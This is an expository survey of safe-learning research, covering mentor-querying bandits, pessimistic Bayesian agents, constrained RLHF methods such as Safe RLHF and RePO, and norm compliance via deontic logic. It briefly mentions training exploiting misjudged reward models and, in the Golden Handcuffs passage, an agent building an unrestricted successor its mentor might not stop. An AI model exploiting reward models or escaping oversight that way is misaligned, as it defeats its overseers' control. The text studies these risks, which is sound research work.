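### Why occasional questions can fail

Asking the mentor serves part of the purpose of a known safe action in a safe linear bandit, because asking is always as safe as the mentor. But Plaut and colleagues prove that being able to ask is not enough in general. For any algorithm that asks in a share of rounds that goes to zero, there are problems on which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

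The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of the two available actions is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section and slightly risky in between, with the highest risk in the middle. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the perfectly safe action can differ from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

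Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the risk rises by at most one unit per unit of distance along the line. A wrong choice then adds a risk of at most one in 20,000. If the learner asks 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections remain unexplored. It can only guess in those sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. These risks add up to about 11, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

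The number of sections can be neither too large nor too small. With a million sections, each mistake would add so little risk that a learner that was wrong in every round would still survive with at least 61% probability. With fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask about every section. The construction works because, whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the number of sections can be set between the two. Knowing all the inputs in advance doesn't help the learner.

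### Follow a policy, but ask about unfamiliar cases

The construction needs a mentor whose behavior can follow any pattern. If the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, such as "open the valve above a certain pressure", Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both goals. It starts by giving equal weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class. It then does the following in each round.

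1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor as a random check, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Pick a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Among the unfamiliar cases already asked about, find the closest one in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that case is too far away, or there is none, ask the mentor and store the answer.
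5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The random checks are a version of Hedge, a standard learning method, and keep the number of mistakes low. The distance test limits the harm from each mistake. Suppose the chosen policy would open the valve at a pressure of 0.52, and the mentor once opened it at 0.53. Even if the mentor would have kept it shut at 0.52, the two pressures are so close that opening it should add little risk.

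The formal version of this assumption is local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

With L = 1, using the answer from input 0.53 at input 0.52 loses at most 0.01. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far an input is from earlier ones.

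### A million rounds

With n numbers in each input, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives both values for a million rounds, or one decision a minute for almost two years, with L set to 1 and other constants and logarithms left out.

| | One reading (n = 1) | Ten readings (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the learner asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
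| Mistakes | 100 | about 2 |
| Regret (mistakes × distance) | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Share of rounds with a random check | 10% | 72% |
| Questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |

With one reading, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one percentage point below the mentor's, and the mentor answers about 140 questions a day. With ten readings, the mentor answers questions about roughly 1,000 of the day's 1,440 decisions, yet the bound still allows the learner to cause a catastrophe about half the time.

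The difference comes from the number of cases needed to cover the space of inputs. Covering a line with cases spaced 0.0001 apart takes 10,000 cases, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing would take 10^40. The learner therefore has to rely on answers about much less similar cases, and even two mistakes can be too many. With ten readings, it would need about 10^42 rounds to bring regret down to 0.01. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the guarantee is useful only when a few numbers are enough to describe the situation.

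### What fails without each assumption

Without local generalisation, a single mistake could be fatal even in a case that looks familiar. If every departure from the mentor's action leads to certain catastrophe, the learner must avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner cannot do this by asking the mentor only a few questions, even for learnable policies and well-behaved inputs.

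Whether the assumption holds depends on how the inputs are described. In the follow-up paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to represent them as very different. They acknowledge that their method needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has.

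The impossibility theorem applies unless the class of policies is learnable. The usual measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. The VC dimension is 1 for rules with a single pressure threshold, because no such rule opens the valve at a low pressure and shuts it at a higher one. It equals the number of sections in the construction with sections, which grows without limit.

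A finite VC dimension is known to be enough only if the inputs are smoothed. An adversary who could pick every pressure exactly might always pick one in the gap where the learner doesn't yet know the mentor's threshold. Under smoothing, the adversary instead picks a distribution that gives no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, an input has at most a 1% chance of landing in a gap that covers 0.1% of the line. Smoothing is unnecessary if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when the learner sees the right answer after every round, and it is infinite for threshold rules. Plaut and colleagues show that some classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension are still manageable without smoothing, but whether this is true of every class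 with a finite VC dimension is an open question.

### Bayesian learners that ask for help

Other learners decide when to ask by keeping a probability for each possible model of the world. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with a trap in which one action earns 1 per round and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run in at least one of the two cases.

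Kosoy's learner can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and it drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates.

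This learner can do much better than its advisor. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough, because the learner needs the advisor only to show which actions are safe. In Plaut and colleagues' model, by contrast, the learner tries to match its mentor, so a worse mentor lowers the target.

For an effective horizon of a million rounds, and ignoring all other factors, Kosoy's bounds are about 32,000 on regret and about 32 on the number of delegations. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it is 1,000 times larger, which is more than all the reward available. The analysis also requires a finite number of states, whereas a real plant may never be in exactly the same state twice.

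In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow far more general worlds. Their agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this plan, and always asks when the worst case of every plan is zero. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero.

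A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. Suppose nobody at the plant has ever mixed two particular chemicals. One possible world-model matches the real world until someone mixes them, then gives zero reward forever. Past observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the agent must consider this model, so its worst-case reward for mixing the chemicals is zero. It therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

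The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where β is the share of its belief the agent considers, w is its initial belief in the true model, and c is the relative weight of the model with the disaster. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, the agent must consider all but one ten-millionth of its belief to keep this bound at 1%. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps because it raises w. Cohen and Hutter give no rate at which the agent improves, and computing its beliefs is intractable except in very simple cases.

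Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the reward scale to get a similar effect in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, so an agent used to high rewards expects that it can gain little from a new scheme but could lose a lot. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or less. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most (1 − q) − L·q, so it hands over once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 2% when L = 99.

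The agent also learns from mentors by letting them act at random times, less and less often. It does about as well as the best mentor, or better, in all but about T^(2/3) of the first T rounds. If L is large enough, its optimising policy is never the first to trigger an event with a short description. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required, and the performance bound grows at least as fast as L². Twenty extra bits multiply L by about a million and the bound by at least 10^12, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 10^36.

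Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable and that it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It could also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) implements a small worst-case learner that can run on a computer, for problems whose state doesn't change. The learner averages over possibilities that have meaningful probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learners, but it has no mentor to ask.

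### Actions with lasting consequences

In the valve model, the learner is compared with the mentor on the inputs the learner meets. A learner that has ruined the plant could therefore look good from then on, because the mentor couldn't do any better with a ruined plant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a learner that asks few questions could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation and nobody resets it.

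The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues answers yes, under much the same assumptions. It models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Regret now compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state. In Kosoy's trap, a learner that starts with the wrong action has a regret of almost T.

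The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe. That algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these functions give the probability that an action leads to a particular set of states. A learner that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of them must therefore reach each set of states with nearly the same probability as the mentor. If R bounds the learner's total regret in the catastrophe model, its loss of reward is at most (T + 1)·R. So if R shrinks to zero as T grows, the loss grows more slowly than T.

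Over T rounds with n readings, regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, each is about 32,000 with one reading and 534,000 with ten. The maximum reward is a million, so the learner loses about 3% of it with one reading and may lose more than half with ten. The learner also gets all its information from the mentor, although it might learn something from its own experience. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could replace many of the questions, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

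### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a bandit in which the learner must either commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss has no limit. The learner knows that committing is good for one familiar input and that the reward changes gradually with distance from that input.

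Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every arm, but here a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Even with caution, no algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than T if every input is at a distance of T. One commitment could lose about as much reward as the learner could gain in the whole run, while always abstaining could mean missing all of that gain.

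Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. At shorter distances, it divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that doing so is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret grows more slowly than T. With one reading and a million rounds, the main term of the bound is 10,000, but the logarithmic factors multiply it by about 190. The result is about 1.9 million, more than the million that a learner could lose by always abstaining.

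The algorithm still makes mistakes, but limits their size relative to the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 cancels everything a learner could earn in 1,000 rounds, but only 0.1% of what it could earn in a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any error in their model, and suggest an alternative model with traps that the learner can never leave.

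## How do learned limits enter the training of language models?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, before deploying them, so training can tolerate some mistakes that would be irreversible at a chemical plant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model receives a prompt and generates a response, the response gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If each conversation is a single exchange, this is a contextual bandit, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The prompt is the context, the response is the arm, and the language model is the policy.

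The reward comes from human preferences, an approach that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used to train the InstructGPT models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If R is the reward model's score, the usual assumption is that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

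1 / (1 + e^−(R(y) − R(y′))).

A lead of two points therefore means that 88% of people prefer y.

Human comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a model trained only for a high score may drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, such as ones full of bold words or emoji. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before RLHF. With this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(ηR), where R is the response's reward and η sets how much the reward counts. If two responses start out equally likely and score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one's probability rises to 73% when η is 1 and to 99% when η is 5.

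### A second model for harm

When a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, a response's helpfulness can outweigh the harm it does. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore trained a separate cost model, which turns the problem into a constrained bandit. Annotators first marked each response as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a prompt that asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often on these separate questions (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%).

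The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-harmful labels. The rankings show which of two responses is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. The labels set that limit at a cost of zero, because training fits the cost C so that the probability of a "harmful" label is 1/(1 + e^−C). A response with a cost of 0 is equally likely to get either label, and the probability of "harmful" is 88% at a cost of 2 and 12% at −2. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training put 85% to 96% of responses on the correct side of zero.

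### Adjusting the price

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average over all prompts and responses instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ −d.

The designer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. As in budget problems, the algorithm turns the constraint into a price λ and trains the model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ). It regularly updates the price by the rule

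ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average C + d).

If the penalty weight λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the average harm score is 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.22. It falls when the average is below the limit. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adjusted one.

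The whole process ran three times, starting from a small chat model called Alpaca-7B. Each round had four steps.

1. Collect prompts. From the second round on, these included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses.
2. Generate responses with the current model, and have annotators label them.
3. Train a new reward model and a new cost model on the labels.
4. Train the language model against both, without changing either.

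On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful than the original.

### Successors to Safe RLHF

The average-cost objective remains common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as standard and reuses the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same Lagrange multiplier update to models that also process images. Other researchers try to make the method simpler or more reliable.

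The original procedure needs a lot of computation because it trains several models repeatedly. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, an alternative that needs less computation and trains the language model directly on labelled pairs. Whenever people preferred a harmful response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe response counts as preferred. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates its response.

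Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore requires the limit on average cost to hold with high probability.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses a different method, PbCRL, to infer the constraint from preferences. The win rates below show how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

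| Method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

Training on reward alone also made the model less harmful, which the paper attributes to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in language tasks. PbCRL and Safe RLHF have almost the same average cost, but their harmlessness win rates differ by more than five percentage points, so average cost evidently doesn't capture everything that matters to the judges.

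### When safe responses offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets safe responses make up for harmful ones. If 99 prompts get responses with a cost of −0.1 and one gets a response with a cost of 9, the average is −0.009, and the model satisfies the constraint. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". It resembles the cancellation of violations over time, except that here the harmful and safe responses affect different users.

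The cost scale makes the problem worse. Lowering a refusal's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its probability of a "harmful" label from 0.7% to less than 0.01%, which makes no practical difference. But when costs are averaged, this decrease offsets an increase from 0 to 5 in another response's cost, which raises that response's probability of a "harmful" label from 50% to 99%.

Counting only the excess helps if the learner calculates it for each prompt before averaging. The average excess in the 100-prompt example is then 0.09. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which sets a minimum instead of a maximum, averages first and then reports any shortfall. Averaging first in the 100-prompt example would give an excess of zero.

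Peng and colleagues' algorithm, RePO, replaces C with max(0, C). For responses in each batch that are within the limit, it increases only the reward, so making a safe response safer earns no credit. For responses above the limit, it also penalizes cost. The penalty's weight grows with the average excess, up to a cap, and never falls. The next table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models, as judged by the cost model and OpenAI's GPT-4.

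| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

After Safe RLHF, the average cost of both models is far below zero, yet 9% and 23% of their responses still exceed the limit. RePO reduces these shares to 4% and 9% and slightly raises the average helpfulness score, which Safe RLHF lowers. GPT-4's verdicts are stronger evidence for RePO than the cost model's, because the cost model was also used in training. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. The GPT-4 test used a different mix of prompts, so the cost model's errors may explain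 only part of the difference between the last two columns.

### A price for each prompt

RePO uses the same penalty weight for all prompts, although some are much harder than others. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own limit and penalty weight. An example's weight rises while the model exceeds that example's limit, so training puts more emphasis on hard examples and less on easy ones.

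In the safety test, the model must refuse each harmful request with at least a set probability. For each harmless request, the probability of refusal must stay below another threshold, so the model can't satisfy the constraints by refusing everything. Because these limits apply to probabilities, like the limits on lotteries in bandit problems, the model may still occasionally answer a harmful request.

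Hounie and colleagues measured the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples. Replacing a limit on the average with separate penalty weights reduced this loss from 0.31 to 0.09 in the safety test, from 18 to 9.4 in a test where the model had to decide when to use software tools, and from 120 to 2.4 in a document-ranking test. In the ranking test, a stricter average limit and a larger fixed penalty each left the largest violations almost unchanged.

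The model trained with separate penalty weights refused every harmful prompt in one test set, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by about 5%. For methods with an average limit, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by about 9%. All the models had at most seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards.

Strict limits on every example can also cause problems. If an annotator has mislabelled a harmless request as harmful, the penalty weight on that example may keep rising and distort the model's other behaviour. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the algorithm loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the amount, so loosening one limit by 2 adds twice the penalty of loosening two limits by 1 each. This version recovered some helpfulness, but the model refused fewer harmful requests.

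Each Lagrange multiplier belongs to a training example, so a new prompt has none. In the experiments, the improvements carried over to new prompts, but Hounie and colleagues don't prove how many training examples this requires.

### A cost model that stays fixed

In an online bandit, each pull gives new evidence about an arm's true cost, but in Safe RLHF and RePO, the cost model doesn't change while the language model trains. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful response a cost of −1, it will do so every time that response comes up, and a high reward will make the response more common. The developers can correct the error only between runs, when annotators label new responses.

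A fixed cost model has advantages too. It can score several responses to the same prompt. Most training responses also never reach a user, so a violation during training does little harm, as in the driving simulator.

Training searches for responses with a high reward and a low estimated cost, and some of the best-scoring ones will be responses that the models misjudged. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this problem for reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller ones on its preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences, retrained the smaller reward model and trained the language model.

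The small reward models became harder to exploit with each round, especially when they trained on data from all earlier rounds. For most methods, gains levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four. Cost models learn from similar data, so they probably have the same weakness, but the experiment didn't test them.

One remedy is to allow for the model's uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes methods that train several reward models or use the lower end of a confidence interval for the reward. The equivalent for costs would be to use the upper end, as a cautious bandit learner does when it builds its pessimistic set. This helps only where the models' estimates differ or the interval is wide. If every annotator overlooked the same kind of harm, all the cost models could underestimate its cost with little uncertainty.

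### Learning the limit during training

Some methods collect human judgements while the language model trains, but most of the theory concerns rewards. Zhao and colleagues analyse a learner that first collects judgements on the reference policy's responses, then on an improved policy's responses. If the reference policy's responses are varied enough, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε judgements to reach an error of ε, instead of 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, that is 100 judgements instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors.

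Optimism can work badly when the feedback consists of comparisons. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that existing optimistic methods may keep choosing comparisons that don't resolve the most important uncertainties, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, for an extremely long time. Their own method has regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive setting. With β = 1, that is on the order of 10,000 over a million rounds.

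In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also learn about the limit during training. Every version of the model that generates responses for the judges must stay within the limit. Their algorithm uses neither a reward model nor a cost model.

1. Start with a model that is known to be safely within the limit.
2. Generate responses and ask several people whether each is acceptable. Use the answers to estimate the margin, which is the distance to the limit, and subtract an allowance for error.
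3. Make copies of the model with small random changes. Ask people to compare their responses with the original's for helpfulness and harmlessness.
4. Use the answers to find the change that most increases helpfulness + η·ln(margin), where η is a small positive number.
5. Make that change, but keep it small enough that the margin shrinks by at most half. Then repeat from step 2.

The logarithm gives the margin more weight as the model approaches the limit. With η = 0.1, an extra 0.01 of margin is worth 0.002 units of helpfulness when the margin is 0.5, and 0.02 units when it is 0.05. In Safe RLHF, the weight responds to violations, so it rises only after the model has crossed the limit.

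Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and compared it with a method that adjusts a penalty. Their algorithm stayed within the limit in all three runs and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The penalty-based method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of the successive versions of its model exceeded the limit. Staying within the limit throughout therefore reduced the improvement in helpfulness by about a third.

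The method needs a very large number of human answers. For d adjustable parameters and an error of ε, the bound is of order ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, up to logarithms. With eight parameters and an error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 300 billion answers, ignoring constants. The experiment trained only eight parameters and still used about 157 million judgements per run, all simulated with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The limit still applies to an average over prompts, so a model can stay within it throughout training and give some users harmful responses.

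## Can ethical and legal rules be written as bandit constraints?

Safe RLHF's cost model combines 14 kinds of harm into one number with one threshold. Ethical and legal rules usually have more structure. Many apply only under certain conditions, some make exceptions to others, and some set out what people must do after breaking a rule.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies such rules, divides norms into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Logicians write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q holds", and F(p | q) and P(p | q) for the corresponding prohibition and permission.

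The simplest norms fit the bandit model well. To forbid an action, a designer can give it a cost of 1, give all other actions a cost of 0, and set a per-round limit of 0. To make an action obligatory, the designer gives every other action a cost of 1. If the norm has a condition, the cost depends on the context. Exceptions, conflicts, deadlines, and duties that follow a violation are harder to express.

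### Exceptions and conflicts

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not exceed the speed limit, but ought to if their child is dying and they are on the way to hospital. A contextual bandit can represent this exception if the context shows whether there is an emergency. Speeding then counts as 1 violation on ordinary trips and 0 in an emergency. Without that information, the learner can only estimate the average over all trips. If one trip in a thousand is an emergency, speeding averages 0.999 violations per trip, and the learner never speeds, even in an emergency.

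Sometimes two norms conflict and neither is an exception to the other. A driver who has promised to pick up two people at the same time in different towns must break at least one promise. Every action then violates a norm, so no action can satisfy a constraint that allows zero violations, and the learner needs information about which violation is worse.

How to treat a conflict may also depend on its cause. The driver with the dying child didn't cause the conflict, so Neufeld sees no reason to penalise the speeding. But if an agent's own choices leave it unable to obey every norm, a designer may want to penalise all its options, by different amounts, to give it a reason to avoid such situations.

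### A duty that follows a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when another obligation has been violated. For example, suppose a clinic ought to see every patient on the day of the appointment (action a). If it doesn't, it ought to phone the patient that day (action b). It can also do neither (action c). Counting 1 for each broken obligation gives these costs:

- a: 0, full compliance
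- b: 1, a violation with repair
- c: 2, a violation without repair.

The reward is the share of the doctor's time left for other work, which is 0.2 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.8 for c. The table shows what the clinic does under different decision rules on a normal day and on a day when the doctor is ill and a is unavailable.

| Decision rule | Normal day | Doctor ill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward with a cost of at most 0 | a | No permitted action |
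| Highest reward with a cost of at most 1 | b | b |
| Highest value of reward − 0.2 × cost | b | b |
| Highest value of reward − 0.6 × cost | a | b |
| Lowest available cost, then highest reward | a | b |

A yes-or-no limit at 0 rejects both b and c, so it gives the clinic no reason to phone when the doctor is ill. A limit of 1 separates b from c, but it also lets the clinic phone patients on normal days instead of seeing them. A penalty per unit of cost gives the right choices only if it is above 0.5, and that threshold would change with the rewards. The last rule always works here because it sets the limit at the lowest cost achievable on the day.

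An overseer who only objects or stays silent causes the same problem as the limit at 0. The overseer objects to both b and c, so the learner never finds out that phoning is better than doing nothing.

The costs 0, 1 and 2 also only rank the actions, but the distances between them matter once a learner averages them. Seeing half the patients and ignoring the other half has an average cost of 1, the same as phoning everyone. Raising the cost of c to 10 would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the first plan's average to 5. A cumulative constraint or a lottery over actions therefore requires a judgement about how much worse c is than b, which the two obligations don't provide.

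### When the learner's past decides its duties

In the clinic example, the violation and the repair happen in the same round. If the clinic instead had to phone the following day, whether it owed a call today would depend on what it did yesterday. The designer can add a yes-or-no entry, "call owed", to the context, which makes the cost a function of context and action again.

But now the learner influences its own contexts, which the contextual bandit model rules out. A bandit learner optimizes only the current round, so when it decides whether to miss a patient, it doesn't account for the call it will have to make the next day. Regret also becomes misleading, as it did for the learner that had ruined its plant. If a clinic misses patients every Monday and phones them every Tuesday, its Tuesday choices look perfect because a comparator with the same calls to make would phone too, even though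 the clinic could have avoided those calls by not missing the patients on Monday.

The appropriate model is a Markov decision process, as it was for actions with lasting consequences. The state must include everything the learner has to remember to follow the norms. Reinforcement learning methods for such problems choose actions by their total expected reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight.

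Deadlines require memory for the same reason. A resource deadline limits how many rounds the learner has, whereas a legal deadline requires it to do something before a certain event. If a report is due by Friday, doing nothing on Thursday night is a violation only if the learner hasn't already submitted it. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) distinguishes these achievement obligations from maintenance obligations, which require something to stay true until the deadline, such as keeping a phone switched off until a film ends.

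A finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur, can record the relevant history. For the clinic, the states "nothing owed" and "call owed" are enough. The learner's state then combines the state of the world with the state of every automaton, so ten norms with two states each can multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

Designers also have to check what an agent does after it violates an obligation, even though it may never do so in normal operation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to make sure that an order follows. To check such duties, designers find the states in which the agent has violated the first obligation and test whether it meets the second from there. In one test, this meant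 forcing the agent to make a wrong move.

### A supervisor that reasons about norms

Neufeld's work builds on a normative supervisor from 2021, a program that checks a learner's actions against a set of written norms at each step.

1. Translate the current situation into facts, such as "the light is red".
2. Combine these facts with the norms, written as logical rules.
3. Use a theorem prover to derive which actions are forbidden.
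4. Let the learner choose the best of the remaining actions.
5. If every action is forbidden, recommend those that violate the least.

The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which a conclusion normally holds but an exception or a stronger rule can override it. For example, drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. People see at once how these rules fit together, but the program also needs definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe".

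Neufeld also used the supervisor during training, to penalize the learner whenever the prover could show that an action was forbidden. The test used a small version of the Pac-Man game from the experiments on learning from demonstrations, with one ghost that moved at random. The written norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent and defined eating a ghost as not benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

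| Training | Supervisor active in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because it only intervened at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start. Penalties during training teach the agent to plan ahead, but they left a violation in about one game in seven. Combining the two worked best, with a single accidental violation when Pac-Man hit the ghost just as it ate the capsule that makes ghosts edible. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat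 the ghost, the agents trained with penalties went back to playing exactly like the unrestricted agent.

The size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies have the fewest violations, since doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty and keeps their order the same. But the designer still has to put the norms ahead of the points. Neufeld tried two ways of doing this, a large enough weight on the penalties and a strict ranking that compares penalties first and points second. Both led to the same policy in the small game.

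The method fails on contrary-to-duty obligations. If a is obligatory and the agent can take only one action at a time, it follows strictly that b and c are forbidden. This overrides the defeasible rule that b is obligatory when the agent doesn't do a. The prover classifies b and c the same way, so the learner gets the same penalty for both, as in the clinic with a limit of 0. Neufeld suggests that penalties might have to increase with the number of norms an action violates.

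### Restraining bolts

Another approach attaches a separate reward or penalty to each norm. It began with *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), named after a Star Wars device that makes droids obey. An authority writes requirements in temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until", and the agent earns additional reward for satisfying them. The requirements can refer to features of the world that the agent doesn't use for its own task. A program converts each requirement into an automaton that tracks the relevant history.

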